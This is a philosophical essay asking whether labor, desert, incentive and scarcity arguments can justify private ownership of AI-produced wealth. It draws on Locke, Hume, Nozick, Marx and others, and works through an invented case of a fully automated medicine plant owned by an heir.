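# Can labor and desert justify private property when machines do the work?

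## What justifies property, and what changes when machines do the work?

Private property is a system in which particular people hold exclusive rights to use, manage, profit from and transfer particular things. Every modern society mixes it with other arrangements. Individuals own bicycles, but anyone may walk down the street, and the state runs the military bases. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether private property is justified. Several of the best-known defenses are based on the idea that people own what they labor on, that they deserve what they contribute, or that they will not produce much unless they can keep the proceeds. Artificial intelligence challenges all of these defenses because it can separate output from human effort. When a machine invents and makes a product, the owner of the proceeds may have done none of the work.

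### Ownership as a bundle of rights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) contrasts private property with two alternatives. Under common property, every member of a society may use a resource, such as a village pasture. Under collective property, the community decides as a body how to use it. Under private property, the owner decides and owes nobody an explanation. The owner of a steel factory, for example, may close it for her own reasons, even if this badly hurts her employees and the town. If the workers occupy the building, she can call the police to remove them. The police then enforce, at public expense, a decision in which the public had no part. Private property therefore always needs a public justification, addressed to people who own little as well as to those who own a lot.

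Lawyers and philosophers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights, a view they associate with a 1961 essay by the legal scholar A. M. Honoré. An ordinary owner has a liberty to use the thing, a right to keep others off it, a power to let them in, and a power to transfer the whole title to someone else. The law can remove some of these rights. Some countries let walkers cross private land, and the owner of a historic building may be free to run it as a shop or a hotel but not to demolish it. Critics reply that the bundle view misses what ownership is, and many of them put the right to exclude at its center. Munzer argues in *Property and Disagreement* that these challenges fail. Little of what follows depends on who is right. It matters more that the rights can be separated, because an argument may support one without supporting another. For example, someone who runs a machine well may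 have a good claim to go on running it, a weaker claim to all of its income, and a still weaker claim to decide who gets it after death.

In the narrow sense, property covers only physical things such as land and furniture, while in the broader sense it covers any right that can pass to another person, including bank balances, patents and company shares. AI capital means the models, chips, data centers, robots and company shares through which people produce and own machine output. Only the broader sense covers all of it, because much of it isn't physical.

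### Three questions about ownership

Lawrence Becker, as Clarke and Kohler explain in *Justifications for property rights* (2012), separated the question why there should be any property rights at all from the question what sorts of people should own what sorts of things, and on what conditions. For machine-made wealth it helps to split the matter a little further:

- Why have private property at all, when common or collective property is available?
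- Why should this person hold this thing?
- How much may one person hold?

It is easy to confuse reasons for having property rules, reasons for making property private, and reasons why a particular person should own something. Without property rules a society would be in constant conflict, but this shows only that it needs rules of some kind, and some societies have lasted for millennia without private property in land. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume better explained why we have the institution, but he said almost nothing in favor of any particular owner. In Hume's account, people first acquired their holdings through force, cunning and luck, then found that they would all gain by agreeing to stop fighting over them. Such an agreement can be worth keeping even if the holdings it protects are unfair.

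How a right should be distributed also depends on whether it is a good right to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two unjust societies, one in which only nobles may own slaves and one in which only men may vote. In both, the law grants a right arbitrarily, but the remedy for the first is to abolish the right, and for the second to extend it. Similarly, an objection to a few people owning all the AI capital could support either ending private ownership of it or extending ownership to many more people. A limit on how much one person may own can be necessary even when every holding was acquired legitimately, because a monopoly over the main means of production can destroy the market efficiency that made private property attractive.

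### Labor, desert and incentives

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke gave the labor justification for property: working on unowned things makes them yours, within limits. His argument starts from a world that belongs to everyone in common, in which each person owns their own body and labor. Someone who clears and plants a field that nobody held puts labor into it, dispossesses no one, and adds to the food supply. One limit is Locke's proviso that whoever takes from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. The new owner may then sell the field or give it away. On this view, most owners hold their property through a chain of such transfers that goes back to somebody's work, and this history must have actually happened. Robert Nozick, the best-known modern defender of this kind of historical account, conceded that a state need not respect holdings that could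 have arisen in the right way but did not.

Desert is being worthy of something because of what one has done or is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a typical desert claim names a person, a thing the person deserves, and a desert basis, which is the fact that makes the person deserving. For example, a student deserves a high grade because she did excellent work. Entitlement, by contrast, is whatever the rules in force give a person. If a grandfather leaves his whole fortune to a rich grandchild who always treated him badly, and nothing to a poor one who was kind to him, the law entitles the unkind grandchild to the money, but the kind one may deserve at least some of it. Most philosophers also accept that the desert basis must exist before the desert does, so nobody can deserve a reward now for something he will only do next year, though there are disputed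 counterexamples. Desert can be used to defend property in a strong or a modest version. The strong version, that the rich are rich because they worked hard and the poor are poor because they were idle, does not fit any actual economy. The modest version holds only that private property, alone among the available systems, lets people who take on the burdens of prudence and hard work expect some reward that the idle do not get.

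According to the incentive justification, people should keep returns because the prospect of them brings about useful work, saving or invention. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham held, as J. W. Harris recounts, that only property could supply the incentive that industry needs. Unlike arguments from labor and desert, which rest on what somebody has already done, this one depends on how people will behave. If an inventor would have done the same work for half the return, the argument supports only half the return, whatever the inventor's merits. Bentham, who also cared a great deal about secure expectations, concluded that a society should mostly leave existing holdings in place whatever their origin. Someone who justifies property by labor or desert could hardly accept that without first checking how the holdings were acquired.

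### Wages, rents and shares of income

The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor when everything else stays the same, and the marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more machine or building. If a bakery with ten bakers sells 500 loaves a day and an eleventh baker brings that to 530, the eleventh baker's marginal product is 30 loaves. The bakery will not willingly pay that baker more than 30 loaves bring in, so marginal product sets a rough ceiling on the wage. Once machines can bake every loaf the shop can sell, the marginal product of another baker is zero.

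Labor's share of income is the fraction of an economy's total income that people receive for working. It equals *wL*/*Y*, where *w* is the average wage, *L* is the amount of labor and *Y* is total income. The rest, 1 − *wL*/*Y*, is capital's share, which goes to owners as profits, interest, dividends and the like. Labor's share can fall even when pay rises. If total income rises from 100 to 300 while total wages rise from 60 to 90, workers earn 50% more in total, but their share drops from 60% to 30%. If labor came to add almost nothing to output, employers would have little reason to pay for it, which is why some economists expect capital's share to approach 100%.

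Economic rent is income above what is needed to bring a resource into use, and it is only loosely related to what tenants pay. A landowner who would let a field for 10 and gets 60 collects an economic rent of 50. For an invention, the amount depends on whether one calculates it before or after the invention exists. Once a drug exists, its maker would keep producing it for a little more than the cost of production, so any income above that looks like rent. But before the drug existed, the prospect of that income may have attracted the money for the research.

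### How much of the work machines do now

AI can do more or less of the work, and at the low end it assists a worker. A programmer who pastes a few lines of code from a chatbot into a file is using a tool, and arguments from labor and desert apply to that programmer about as well as to a carpenter with an electric saw.

In some projects, AI does most of the work under human direction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an example in *When AI builds itself*. Researchers gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each team was scored on how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative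 hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, although the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The humans surely deserve some of the credit for that, though it is hard to say how much.

Full automation is the extreme case, in which machines can do all economically valuable work, including choosing which problems to work on, so that human labor adds almost nothing to output.

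Full automation has not arrived. AI laboratories are probably among the most automated workplaces, and even they are somewhere in the middle of this range. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reported for Reuters on figures that Anthropic released in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research and worked fully autonomously on none. The degree of automation also depends greatly on what one measures. In May, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but Anthropic still found large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals.

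The situation is also changing quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from August to October. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) called most informative. These findings also cover only one company, whose staff work at computers, and a factory with pipes, vats and safety inspections is presumably further behind.

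### The medicine plant

An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. A founder built an AI system with investors' money. Millions of people wrote the text it learned from, most of them without medicine or machines in mind. An heir now owns the plant where the system runs. The system invents and makes a medicine, and the output is worth 100 units a year. No human does any work at any stage, including setting the goal, checking the batches and repairing the pumps. The rest of the economy may be automated to any degree.

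The law gives the heir the full bundle of ownership rights. Much like the owner of the steel factory, the heir may run the plant, shut it down or sell it, and may keep the 100 units. This settles what the heir is legally entitled to, but not whether anyone should own such a plant privately, whether this heir should, or whether one person should be allowed to keep all 100 units or buy up every other plant of the kind.

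People worked to create the plant, so someone who defends property on the basis of labor or desert can appeal to that work. But the work is in the past, many people did it, and the heir did none of it. If the founder's programming counts, the defender needs to explain why the writers' sentences do not. The incentive justification has a different problem, because the system will make the medicine whether or not the heir is paid. Still, the hope of leaving something to an heir may have kept the founder at work, and future founders will notice what happens to this founder's estate.

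Even passing property from founder to heir needs its own defense. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that the idea of private property implies a right to what one can produce, to whatever one can get for it in a fair market, and to give this to anyone one chooses. If an owner dies without a will, Mill thought, giving the estate to the children may or may not be a good arrangement, but "it is no consequence of the principle of private property". On that view, the principle entitles the heir to the plant only if the founder chose to leave it to the heir, and the founder could leave only what the founder had a right to in the first place.

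## Would abundance make property pointless?

Hume thought that property rules are useful only when goods are neither desperately scarce nor unlimited. If he was right, and if machines can one day make nearly everything in any quantity, people would have little reason to own things, and it may not matter whether the heir worked for the medicine plant or deserves it. Some people in the AI industry expect a future like this. Elon Musk told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", as Oluka reported in *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade* (2026). Musk argued that robots and AI would provide more than anyone could consume.

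### Hume on want and plenty

Hume first argued in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that people could do without property rules if they were generous enough or goods were plentiful enough. Nobody can take away the satisfactions of another person's mind, and an attacker who destroys the advantages of someone's body gains nothing by it. But a thief can carry off external possessions intact, and there are never enough of them to meet everyone's desires. Most people also care much more about themselves, their relatives and their friends than about strangers. They therefore need an agreement to stop fighting over possessions. As evidence that generosity or plenty would remove this need, Hume said that married couples stop distinguishing between mine and thine, and that nobody divides up air and water.

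The better-known version is in Hume's *Of Justice*, from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagined a world in which the weather makes clothes unnecessary and wild plants are delicious, so everyone has more than enough without working. There would be no point in calling an object mine, since if you took it I could pick up another just as good. The argument applies separately to each good and each place. Where land is fertile and people are few, they leave it unowned, like air. Where land is plentiful but water is very scarce, people might own the water and leave the land in common. When scarcity is extreme, as after a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owned it before. Even in less urgent shortages, Hume noted, the authorities open private granaries without asking the owners.

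Hume's argument is harder to apply to machines than it looks, for two reasons. First, he measured scarcity against what people want, and he thought that life in society multiplies their wants. He also called the desire to acquire possessions "insatiable". If he was right, an economy could produce a hundred times as much and still be some way from plenty. Second, the plenty in his example comes from nature, so people can take more without anyone's permission, but a patient who wants a second dose from the medicine plant needs the heir's permission.

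### Faraci's reconstruction

The philosopher David Faraci (2014), in *Do Property Rights Presuppose Scarcity?*, turned Hume's remarks into an argument with three premises:

1. A property right is legitimate only if it is necessary.
2. Property rights are necessary only to prevent the injury that one person's use of a good can do to someone else.
3. Using a good of a certain type can injure others in this way only if goods of that type are scarce.

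It follows that nobody can legitimately own goods of a type that isn't scarce. Faraci uses "scarce" to mean roughly "rivalrous", so that one person's having the good stops another from having it. Scarcity here is a property of types of good, not of particular objects. You can't breathe the oxygen molecules in my lungs, but oxygen is so plentiful that my breathing doesn't interfere with yours. "Injury" also has a narrow meaning, which excludes the suffering of a misanthrope who is upset whenever other people have nice things. If that suffering counted, plenty would never prevent injury.

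Faraci accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and uses Locke and Hegel against the third. On Locke's view, someone who makes a chair out of unowned wood owns that particular chair. If you take it, you wrong the maker, even if a warehouse next door is full of identical chairs. Hegel would reach the same result because he thought that people express their personality through what they own. Air and water are therefore misleading examples, because hardly anybody has a special connection to a particular lungful of air.

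Hume could answer that there are no natural rights of the kind Locke and Hegel believed in. But as Faraci points out, many people who use the scarcity argument, usually to attack patents and copyrights, are libertarians who believe in natural rights, so they can't give this answer.

The objection from consequences is to the claim that property rights serve only to prevent injury. Any number of people can use the same formula at once, so formulas aren't scarce. The US Constitution still lets Congress promote progress by giving inventors exclusive rights for a limited time. If exclusive rights lead to more inventions, that is a reason to have them even where nobody's use injures anyone.

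A defender of the scarcity thesis could broaden the definition of "scarce" and argue that a chair that expresses my personality is scarce because no other chair has that connection to me. One of Faraci's reviewers suggested distinguishing empirical scarcity, where there physically isn't enough of something, from normative scarcity, where people restrict access on purpose. Faraci replies that broadening the definition saves the thesis but not its practical use. People who argue that nobody should own abundant goods mean physically abundant goods, and the examples from Locke and Hegel show that a person can have a claim to those.

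These objections succeed against the claim that nobody can ever own something abundant, but they don't help the heir much. No human worked on any particular dose, and it is hard to believe that the heir expresses a personality through the ten-thousandth identical vial. A patient carrying one vial home probably has a stronger connection to it than the heir has to a warehouse full of them. The only objection left for the doses is the one from consequences, which depends on whether keeping people away from the medicine does any good.

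Faraci uses an example similar to the medicine plant to reply to Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian critic of patents. Kinsella argues that owning non-scarce things always limits other people's ownership of ordinary things. For example, if I hold a patent on a boat design, you may not build that boat out of your own wood. Faraci imagines a machine that makes hamburgers at no cost and without ingredients. Even if one person owns the machine and its endless supply of hamburgers, everyone else keeps full control of their own belongings. The same is true of the medicine plant if the heir only locks the gate. But if the heir also holds a patent on the medicine, a neighbor may not make it with their own equipment and chemicals, and Kinsella's objection applies.

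I think the hamburger example also leaves out the harder question of why the owner of an endless pile may turn away a hungry person. Faraci didn't need to answer it, since the argument with Kinsella was about other people's property. The question hardly seems urgent with hamburgers, because people can keep eating what they ate before, but patients may have no other treatment.

### Marx and Cohen on plenty

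Marx thought that once goods were abundant, society would stop distributing them according to labor. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, his 1875 comments on the program of the German socialists, he described two phases of communist society. In the first, society owns the means of production, and each worker receives a certificate for the hours worked, after deductions for things like schools and support for people who can't work. The worker can exchange the certificate for goods that took the same amount of labor to make. Marx thought this was an improvement on capitalism but still unfair, because stronger workers would earn more and workers with several children would have less for each child. In the higher phase, work has become something people want to do, goods are much more plentiful, and people contribute according to ability and receive according to need.

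Marx had gone further in notebooks from 1857–58, in a passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines". He argued that as industry comes to depend on science and machinery, output depends less on how many hours people work, and the worker becomes a kind of watchman beside the machines. Working hours then stop being a sensible measure of wealth, an economy that prices goods by labor breaks down, and everyone could have more free time. *Marx against Marx*, a critical study of the fragment, describes it as odd and out of step with most of his thought. Still, it fits the medicine plant rather well, since the plant has no watchman and a system of labor certificates would have no hours to record.

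Marx did not think that plenty would settle who owns the machines. He argues in the *Critique* that the distribution of consumer goods follows from the distribution of the means of production, and he places common ownership before plenty. Because an heir's plant is privately owned, it falls far short of Marx's higher phase of communism, however many doses it makes.

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher from the Marxist tradition, objected to relying on abundance. As Kandiyali explains in *What Makes Communism Possible?*, Cohen read Marx as hoping for a "technological fix", an abundance so great that nobody would have to give up something because someone else wanted it. Cohen thought the environment ruled this out. In *Equality*, a lecture published by the Gifford Archives, he argued that technical knowledge will keep growing, but the Earth's resources are too limited for production to keep growing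 with it. Marxists used to predict equality because they expected plenty, whereas Cohen demanded it because he expected scarcity to last. If average living standards have to fall, the poor can no longer count on growth to make them better off.

Cohen was sure that the fuels and materials of his time could not give everyone a Western standard of living, but he was less sure that new methods would fail to provide the same comforts. AI could well prove him too pessimistic about those methods, for example by making clean energy much cheaper. But that would still be far short of a world in which people's wants never conflict.

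Kandiyali argues that Marx didn't need such a world. On this reading, communism requires fairly high productivity and people who find fulfillment in making things that others need. That would change both conditions that Hume thought gave rise to property, since goods would be more plentiful and people more willing to provide for each other. Robots could help make goods more plentiful, but there is no obvious reason they would make their owners more generous.

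### What stays scarce

Low prices and plenty are different things, and Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, gives a model of the difference. People in the model want an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and a general resource that they can either use directly or turn into the automated good. Better machines make the automated good cheaper and cheaper. The total rent on land, *R*, is then

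*R* = (*β*/*γ*)(*M* − *E*)

where *M* is the total amount of the general resource, *E* is the amount that goes into the automated good, and *β* and *γ* measure how much people value land and the general resource. Suppose *M* is 100 and people value the two equally. If *E* falls from 40 to 10, land rent rises from 60 to 90. But if the automated good halves in price and people buy twice as much of it, *E* stays the same and so does the rent. If they buy more than twice as much, the rent falls. So cheap goods don't always enrich landowners, as people sometimes assume, but they don't make land any less scarce either.

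Ownership still matters a great deal in this model after everyone has settled how much of the automated good to consume. With the same equal weights, the share of land a person uses is the average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. Someone with 2% of other purchasing power and no land uses 1% of the land. Someone with the same purchasing power who owns 40% of the land uses 21%. The model is purely theoretical and has only one fixed good, so the exact numbers mean little.

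Energy and raw materials will probably stay scarce too. Business Today (2026) reports that even Musk thinks wealth would come to mean mass and energy, which people could presumably still own and fight over.

Computing power is a less certain case. In one of Song's simulations, better technology gets so much more out of a fixed stock of computers that their rent falls from about 64 to almost nothing. In another, output keeps reaching a hard limit set by the computers, and their rent rises from about 446 to 607. Which result is closer to reality depends on whether efficiency gains in chips and models can keep up with growing demand for AI.

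Human time is limited however good machines become. The economist Alex Imas, in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, expected scarcity to shift toward "relational" goods, which people value partly because a human was involved. One example is the handwritten note on a coffee cup in Imas's essay *What will be scarce?*. A robot could copy the handwriting perfectly, but some customers would care that no person had written it.

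Status is scarce for a different reason: not everyone can be ahead of everyone else. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns describes Imas's argument that abundance doesn't satisfy the demand for status goods, which moves to whatever is still scarce and desired by others. If machines built a million identical villas, people would still compete for the one with the best view.

Control over the machines may matter most. In *The Abundance Paradox*, Kalash expects the owners of advanced AI systems, data and computing infrastructure to capture most of the returns, and warns that countries could use access to AI as leverage, much as they used oil in the twentieth century. Control is also worth having apart from the income, because an owner who gave away everything the machines made could still decide what they make and when to switch them off.

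### The doses and the plant

Suppose the medicine plant can make more doses than all the world's patients could take, at almost no cost. One patient's dose then leaves no other patient without one, so Hume's reason for dividing up the doses disappears, though we would still need a modest rule against taking one from somebody's bag.

But that wouldn't explain why the output is worth 100 units a year. If patients could freely take what they needed, a dose would sell for almost nothing. The doses can be worth 100 units only if the plant can't make enough for everyone, or if the heir keeps people out until they pay. Song notes that market power can hold a price above cost even as the cost approaches zero. If the medicine is scarce only because the heir locks the gate, the heir can't use that scarcity to justify the lock. The heir would need another defense, perhaps that the income pays for research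 or rewards the founder's work.

The plant itself is scarce on any of these assumptions. It uses land, electricity and chips that could go to something else, and it can't follow two incompatible production plans at once. If ten thousand people each had the right to reset it, it would probably make very little medicine. Hume's argument therefore still supports rules about who runs the plant, but those rules could put a public agency or a patients' cooperative in charge instead of the heir.

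If there are enough doses for everyone, nobody needs to ask which patients have worked for them or deserve them. People can still ask what gives the heir the right to run the plant, and whether one person should also be allowed to buy up the land, power and computing that other plants would need. An heir who gives the medicine away can still decide to make something else next year, and the patients will have no say unless the rules of ownership give them one.

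## Does owning the machine give you what it makes?

Scarcity may justify some rules about who runs the medicine plant, but it doesn't show why the heir should be the one to run it. Labor might, if Locke's argument in the *Second Treatise* (1689) still works when the labor goes into a machine and the machine makes the product. Nobody works at the plant now, but the founder and others worked on the machine, and that work may give somebody a right to what the machine makes.

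### Locke's argument

Locke starts from the belief that God gave the earth to humankind in common. People have to eat, and an apple can't feed anyone while it still belongs equally to everyone, so there must be some way for one person to make it theirs. Locke's way has four steps:

1. Each person owns their own person, and nobody else has any right to it.
2. Each person therefore owns the labor of their body and the work of their hands.
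3. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes this labor with it, and so joins to it something they own.
4. Nobody else then has a right to the thing, at least where others still have enough, and as good.

Locke asks whether acorns start to belong to the man who eats them when he digests them, eats them, boils them, carries them home or picks them up. Locke chooses the moment the man picks them up, because if that didn't make them his, nothing later could. The man's title therefore begins at that moment, and nothing he does to the acorns afterwards changes it.

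Locke still has to explain why one person's labor should outweigh everyone else's claim to the land. He answers that labor creates most of the value of things. An acre of wheat is worth far more than the same acre left wild, and Locke calls it "a very modest Computation" that labor accounts for 9/10 of the useful products of the earth. He raises this to 99/100 for most products once he adds up every expense. If a field yields 100 bushels and labor accounts for 99 of them, outsiders who take the harvest are mostly taking what somebody else worked for. The fractions are guesses, and they depend on what Locke was willing to count as labor. Helga Varden, in *Locke on Property*, objects that he gave no credit to the ways nomadic peoples used their land.

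Locke counted work far removed from the finished product. In his account, the value of a loaf of bread includes the work of the plowman and the baker, but also of the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the mill. He thought a full list would be almost impossible to write. By the same method, nearly all the value of the plant's medicine comes from human labor, including that of the programmers, the chip engineers and the people whose writing the system learned from. But Locke used the list only to show how much labor as a whole contributes, and he didn't suggest that each worker on it owns part of the bread.

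### The horse and the servant

Locke comes closest to machine labor in section 28, where he lists "the Grass my Horse has bit", turf his servant cut, and ore he dug himself. He says all three become his property without anybody's consent, and attributes them all to "the labour that was mine".

The servant is the easier case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* reports that the political theorist C. B. Macpherson took the turfs as evidence that Locke thought people could sell their labor. The servant sold their own labor for wages, so the turf goes to the employer. The horse never owned its labor or agreed to anything. If its grazing counts as the owner's labor, that can only be because of the owner's relation to the horse. If the AI system is something people can own, the medicine plant is much more like the horse than the servant, so section 28 favors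 the heir.

Locke's example of the grass his horse bites favors the heir only slightly. Locke took his examples from commons that a community keeps open by agreement, and he limited them to places where he already had a right to the grass, turf and ore "in common with others". The horse's owner was already allowed to graze it there, so the grazing determines only which grass becomes his. Somebody presumably also tamed the horse and led it to the pasture, while the heir does no such work. A horse can also eat only so much. Locke thought that nature kept property modest because no one's labor could take in everything, but that limit hardly restricts the owner of a factory that can build more factories.

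The heir has a better argument that doesn't rely on the horse. Unlike the horse, which takes grass from a common, the plant takes very little from one. If the heir buys the chemicals, glass and electricity, the machine makes each dose by rearranging things that the heir already owned and no commoner had a claim to. In Locke's theory, labor creates title only in things that nobody in particular owns, so the heir's claim to the doses doesn't require any labor in them. It depends only on how the heir came to own the plant and the supplies. This argument doesn't cover the formula for the medicine, because nobody can buy the ingredients of an idea.

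### Why labor would give anyone title

Whether the founder's old work can support a claim to new doses depends on why labor gives title. Locke's readers have long disagreed about why it does.

Locke's argument has a problem if labor literally mixes with things. Varden quotes Robert Nozick's objection that if I spill my can of tomato juice into the sea, so that its molecules spread evenly through the water, I lose the juice rather than gain the sea. Bas van der Vossen (2021), in *John Locke on Commercial Society*, adds that labor is something people do, not an ingredient, so talk of mixing is at best a metaphor. The founder's case closely resembles the tomato juice, since a few years of programming would have to spread through an unlimited number of doses. The heir could reply that the running of the machine, which the heir owns, mixes with the chemicals. Title would then pass through the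 machine, but human labor would have nothing to do with it, and Nozick's example shows that adding something you own to something you don't isn't enough to make the second thing yours.

James Tully argued that, for Locke, makers own what they make, much as God owns human beings for having made them, because makers shape materials according to a rational plan. Jeremy Waldron objected that human makers would then have rights as absolute as God's. Gopal Sreenivasan answered that only God creates, and that making without creating gives a weaker right. A. John Simmons rejects the whole model, partly because Locke thought that we own our persons although we didn't make them. If Tully is right, the founder has a good claim to the AI system, but the heir, who made neither the system nor the medicine, has no such claim to either. The founder's claim to the medicine is much weaker, because the founder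 had no plan for it and might not even understand the chemistry.

Hannah Arendt's distinction between labor and work gives another reason to treat the plant and the doses differently. Locke treated the labor of the body and the work of the hands as the same activity, but Arendt separated them. Labor, as Varden explains, meets the recurring needs of life, while work adds lasting things such as tools, roads and houses to a shared world. In *The Human Condition*, Arendt compared Locke's working hands to the Greek craftsman, and his laboring body to those who serve the necessities of life like "slaves and tame animals". Locke's servant and horse both belong with the laboring body. Building the plant looks like work, since it left a lasting object with the founder's design in it. The doses are more like bread, which people use up and replace. Someone who accepts the distinction could give the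 founder a craftsman's claim to the plant without extending it to every dose.

Nozick also asked why labor should give title to the whole object rather than just the value it adds. Philosophy Now's *A Can of Tomato Juice in the Sea* applies this question to patents on genetically modified organisms, where a company has improved a living thing it did not create. If labor gives title only to added value, someone who builds a machine could still claim part of what it earns. Suppose the founder bought parts for 300 units and turned them into a plant worth 1,000, the value of a perpetual income of 100 a year at 10% interest. The founder added 700, or 70% of the plant's value, and so could claim 70 of every 100 units it brings in.

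But some of the 700 came from the writers, whose text cost the founder nothing, and there is no obvious way to tell how much. The figure also depends on events that have nothing to do with the founder's work. Varden's main objection to Lockean theories is that things have no objective value for a natural right to correspond to, since prices change with people's tastes and knowledge. If a rival finds a cheaper cure next year, the value of the founder's contribution may fall to almost nothing.

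Van der Vossen interprets Locke as saying that people own what they make because it is both personal and productive. Their work is part of who they are, and its products benefit other people. The medicine is productive, but it isn't personal to the heir. Van der Vossen also thinks Locke was attacking aristocrats who lived off the rents of inherited land. The heir looks rather like one of them, though those landlords lived off their tenants' work and often left land unused, while the plant is in use and nobody labors in it. Locke complains that people who take land others have improved want "the benefit of another's Pains". Patients who took the doses without paying would not be benefiting from the heir's pains, because the heir took none.

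For Simmons, labor is the activity of bringing things into line with our plans. In *Locke Unlocked*, Claeys (2012) quotes Simmons's fuller definition of labor as free, purposive action that aims to meet needs or make life more convenient. This account fits tools better than the others do. A farmer who sends out a driverless harvester has a plan, and the harvester carries it out. The plant is harder to judge because the system sets its own goals. The founder presumably had a general purpose, such as building something that would find useful drugs. The founder's claim extends to the medicine if a general purpose is enough, but not if the purpose has to be about this particular product. The heir's purpose may be only to leave the machine switched on.

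Simmons also thinks property matters because it lets people direct their own lives, and he faults Locke for not seeing how much wage labor would make the poor depend on the rich. Under full automation, people without property couldn't even sell their labor, so the same concern would be a reason against letting a few heirs own all the plants.

The economist Israel Kirzner based ownership on discovery. As Sazonov (2024) explains in *The Entrepreneurial Theory of Ownership*, Kirzner's rule gives an unowned thing to the first person who notices its potential value and takes possession of it. The founder may have discovered what one could do with a lot of chips and text. But no person discovered the medicine, so Kirzner's rule gives nobody a direct claim to it.

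### The case for the owner

The strongest case for the heir holds even if the heir never worked or had a plan. In Nozick's entitlement theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains, a holding is just if someone first acquired it justly and it was then passed on through just transfers, with any injustice along the way corrected. Nozick asks readers to imagine that everyone starts with what the reader considers a fair share. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends up with $250,000. It is hard to see how this could be unjust if the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way.

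The plant could have a similar history. Landowners sold the site, mining companies sold the metals, and engineers sold their labor for wages, like Locke's servant. Investors put in money from earlier trades, and the founder bought them out and later gave the plant to the heir. If all these people owned what they gave up, and gave it up freely, the heir took nothing from anyone. The doses come from the heir's plant and chemicals, and nobody else seems to have a better claim to them. People generally accept that the owner of a cow owns its calf, and that the owner of a tree owns its apples, even in a year when the owner did nothing for the tree.

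Locke would have accepted much of this. He let people exchange plums for nuts and nuts for a piece of metal, and keep as much metal as they liked, since it doesn't spoil. The classical economists went further. According to Liberty Matters' *Locke and Labour*, they thought people who contribute capital to production contribute stored labor, because somebody had to work to accumulate the capital or to earn the money that paid for it. In that sense the heir also contributes labor, although someone else did the work.

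This history needs a starting point, and Nozick never said which acts of acquisition create title, or why. To show the problem, G. A. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where a neighbor mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin surely doesn't become the neighbor's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Nozick never claimed that every innocent process transfers ownership, but agrees that the example shows how little he offered in place of that claim. The missing principles matter for the plant because the writers didn't sell or give their text to the founder, and most of them never knew about the system. Yet they still have everything they wrote. Without those principles, Nozick's theory can't settle whether the founder wronged them.

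The land, metals and fuel raise an older problem. Nozick wrote that things come into the world already attached to people with entitlements over them. That is nearly true of the doses, but in *Nozick on Appropriation* Cohen calls it false in the sense that matters. He asks why the first people to privatize natural resources weren't stealing what everyone should have held in common. The idea that capital is stored labor has the same weakness. Liberty Matters points out that if a government gave almost all the land to one family at random and then let everybody trade freely, the resulting incomes could hardly count as the fruits of each person's labor.

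The gift to the heir also needs an argument. Sazonov points out that a reason for letting people use something and exclude others from it isn't by itself a reason for letting them transfer all these rights to someone else. For example, the founder may have needed control over the AI system to finish building it, but that doesn't explain why someone who had no part in the project should control it next. Nozick answers that people entitled to dispose of their holdings may surely give them away. That is convincing only if the founder had an unlimited right of disposal to begin with.

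### Machines that design machines

So far the founder has built the machine that makes the medicine. Suppose instead that the founder's system designs a successor, which designs another, and that only the tenth successor invents the medicine. If each new version keeps half of the previous design and replaces the rest, the human share of the design after *n* redesigns is (1/2)^*n*, which is 12.5% after three redesigns and less than 0.1% after ten. These numbers are invented, but the human share shrinks toward zero at any constant rate of replacement. At some point, the founder's labor seems to have too little to do with the product to give anyone title to it.

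If title fades in this way, the founder could claim at most 50 of the 100 units after the first redesign and less than a tenth of a unit after the tenth. The heir could inherit only what was left, and would lose more with each redesign. But the patients didn't design the tenth successor either, so fading would remove the founder's reason for owning the plant without giving anyone else a reason to own it.

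Shares like these are hard to defend, because causal contributions don't usually add up to 100%. Without the founder there would be no tenth successor, so one could just as well credit the founder with all of it. The same is true of the investors, the writers as a group, and whoever invented the transistor. The result is like Locke's endless list of contributors to a loaf of bread, and we can't use it to divide 100 units.

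Ordinary cases suggest that owning what your property produces depends on control and care, not on causal distance. Suppose a rancher catches two wild horses and breeds them. If her family keeps the herd on its own land, most people would agree that the family owns the foals born a century later. If the herd escapes in the first year and spreads across a continent, hardly anyone would say the family owns every horse there. The number of generations is the same in both cases, but only in the first did the family keep control of the horses and look after them.

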